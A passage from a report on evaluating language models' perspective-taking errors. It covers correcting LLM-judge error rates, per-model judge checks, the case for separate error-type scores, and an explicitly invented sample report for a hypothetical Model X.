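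A tester can use a sample like this to correct the judge's reported rate. The judge reported echoing in 32.8% of conversations with reasoning models. If 39/45 of those conversations did contain echoing, and so did 2/45 of the rest, the true rate is about 31%, because the judge's false alarms and misses nearly cancel out. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have underestimated echoing, because three other judges reported more of it, but their human check gives little support for that. The check is also too small to correct the rate reliably for models that rarely echo. A reported rate of 5% would become about 9%, and almost half of that would depend on the two missed conversations.

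That last calculation assumes that the judge is equally reliable for every model, which can be badly wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Scored against those answers, Gemma was 4.8 points better than Qwen. Scored by the judge, Mistral Large, it was 12.7 points worse. The standard correction, using the same error rates for both models, widened that deficit to 33 points, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at recognising Gemma's wrong answers than Qwen's.

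Fiedler therefore recommends checking the judge separately on each model and reporting sensitivity + specificity − 1 for each. This figure is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. It was 0.38 for Qwen and only 0.09 for Gemma, and dividing by Gemma's figure magnified every small error. A weaker claim is appropriate when the figure is low or differs a lot between models.

Another correction, PPI++, performed better in Fiedler's tests. It starts from the error rate people find in a sample of one model's answers and uses the judge only to adjust that rate. In an invented example, if people find errors in 6% of the sample, and the judge finds them in 14% of the sample but 13% of the full set, the simplest version gives 6 + (13 − 14) = 5%. PPI++ gives the adjustment less weight if the judge is poor. Even so, most of its intervals in the biology comparison did not contain the true difference.

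*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), official guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises testers to compare a judge's verdicts with human verdicts on a representative sample. It also suggests using several judges or scoring guides, and advises testers to weigh using a judge against using a rule-based program. The guidance builds on a January 2026 NIST draft, introduced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. For perspective confusion, the simplest improvement is often to rewrite a question so that a program can score the answer.

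### One score or several

There is a reasonable case for a single overall score. People choosing a model want a ranking, and a score based on all the questions has a narrower confidence interval than a score for any one error type. A single score also requires fewer comparisons, so there are fewer false positives. If models that do well on one error type also did well on the others, averaging would lose little information.

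In Ackerman's game, when models answered without thinking, their scores on noticing their own ignorance were unrelated to their scores on the other three conditions. GPT-5.2's average of 81% over the four conditions obscures its chance-level score on one of them. When models thought first, their self-knowledge scores were less clearly distinct from the others, so an overall score is easier to defend for those models.

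The stronger objection is that the importance of an error depends on the use. Two invented models have the same average error rate of 11%:

| | Wrong speaker | Omniscient error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 2% | 20% |
| Model B | 12% | 10% |

Model A is the better choice for writing minutes, and Model B for deciding who still needs to hear about a change. Both get the same equal-weight average, and choosing any other weights means deciding what the model is for. The international network also advises testers to measure the components of an ability separately. A report should therefore give a separate score for each error type. If it adds an overall score, it should state the weights and explain why they suit the intended use.

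### A sample report

Everything in this sample is invented, including the model. The test has 40 story plans with five versions each, for a total of 200 questions. We assume that results within a plan are correlated, so the 200 questions give about as much information as 100 independent ones.

| Setting | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Model | Model X, version of 3 November 2026, through the developer's own service |
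| Dates of the test | 1–3 December 2026 |
| Thinking | On, medium effort; 0.5% of responses reached the length limit, and the report counts these separately |
| Prompt | Full text in an appendix; it says that everyone on the call hears everything said there |
| Prompt development | On 20 other scenes, not in the results |
| Material | 200 new matched pairs of scenes, plus 1,000 role-play conversations |
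| Runs | Four per question at the default temperature, averaged by question; one per role-play conversation |
| Scoring | A program for rooms, names and lists; Model Y as judge for role errors |
| Check on the judge | 100 role errors and 900 sound conversations, all from Model X; sensitivity 91%, specificity 91% |

| Error type | Error rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credited words to the wrong speaker | 3% | 1–8% |
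| Took over the other party's role (corrected; the judge reported 13%) | 5% | 2–8% |
| Tied a pronoun to the wrong person | 8% | 4–15% |
| Wrong about a person's belief, person stayed | 15% | 9–23% |
| Wrong about a person's belief, person left | 33% | 25–43% |
| Listed someone who had missed the fact | 27% | 19–36% |
| Left out someone who had heard it | 10% | 7–14% |
| Wrong about a second-order belief that depends on two events | 48% | 38–58% |

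The report should add the paired result. When the person left, accuracy fell by 18 points on beliefs (interval 7 to 29) and by 5 on the control question, a difference of 13 points (1 to 25). These intervals are wider than the earlier ones because they allow for the shared story plans. The person's absence seems to reduce Model X's accuracy on beliefs beyond the drop on the control question, but this additional effect could be anything from negligible to large.

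Based on these results, a company could reasonably try Model X for meeting minutes, with someone checking the names. It should not use the model to decide who still needs to be told about a room change, because in more than a quarter of cases Model X wrongly treated an absent person as already informed.
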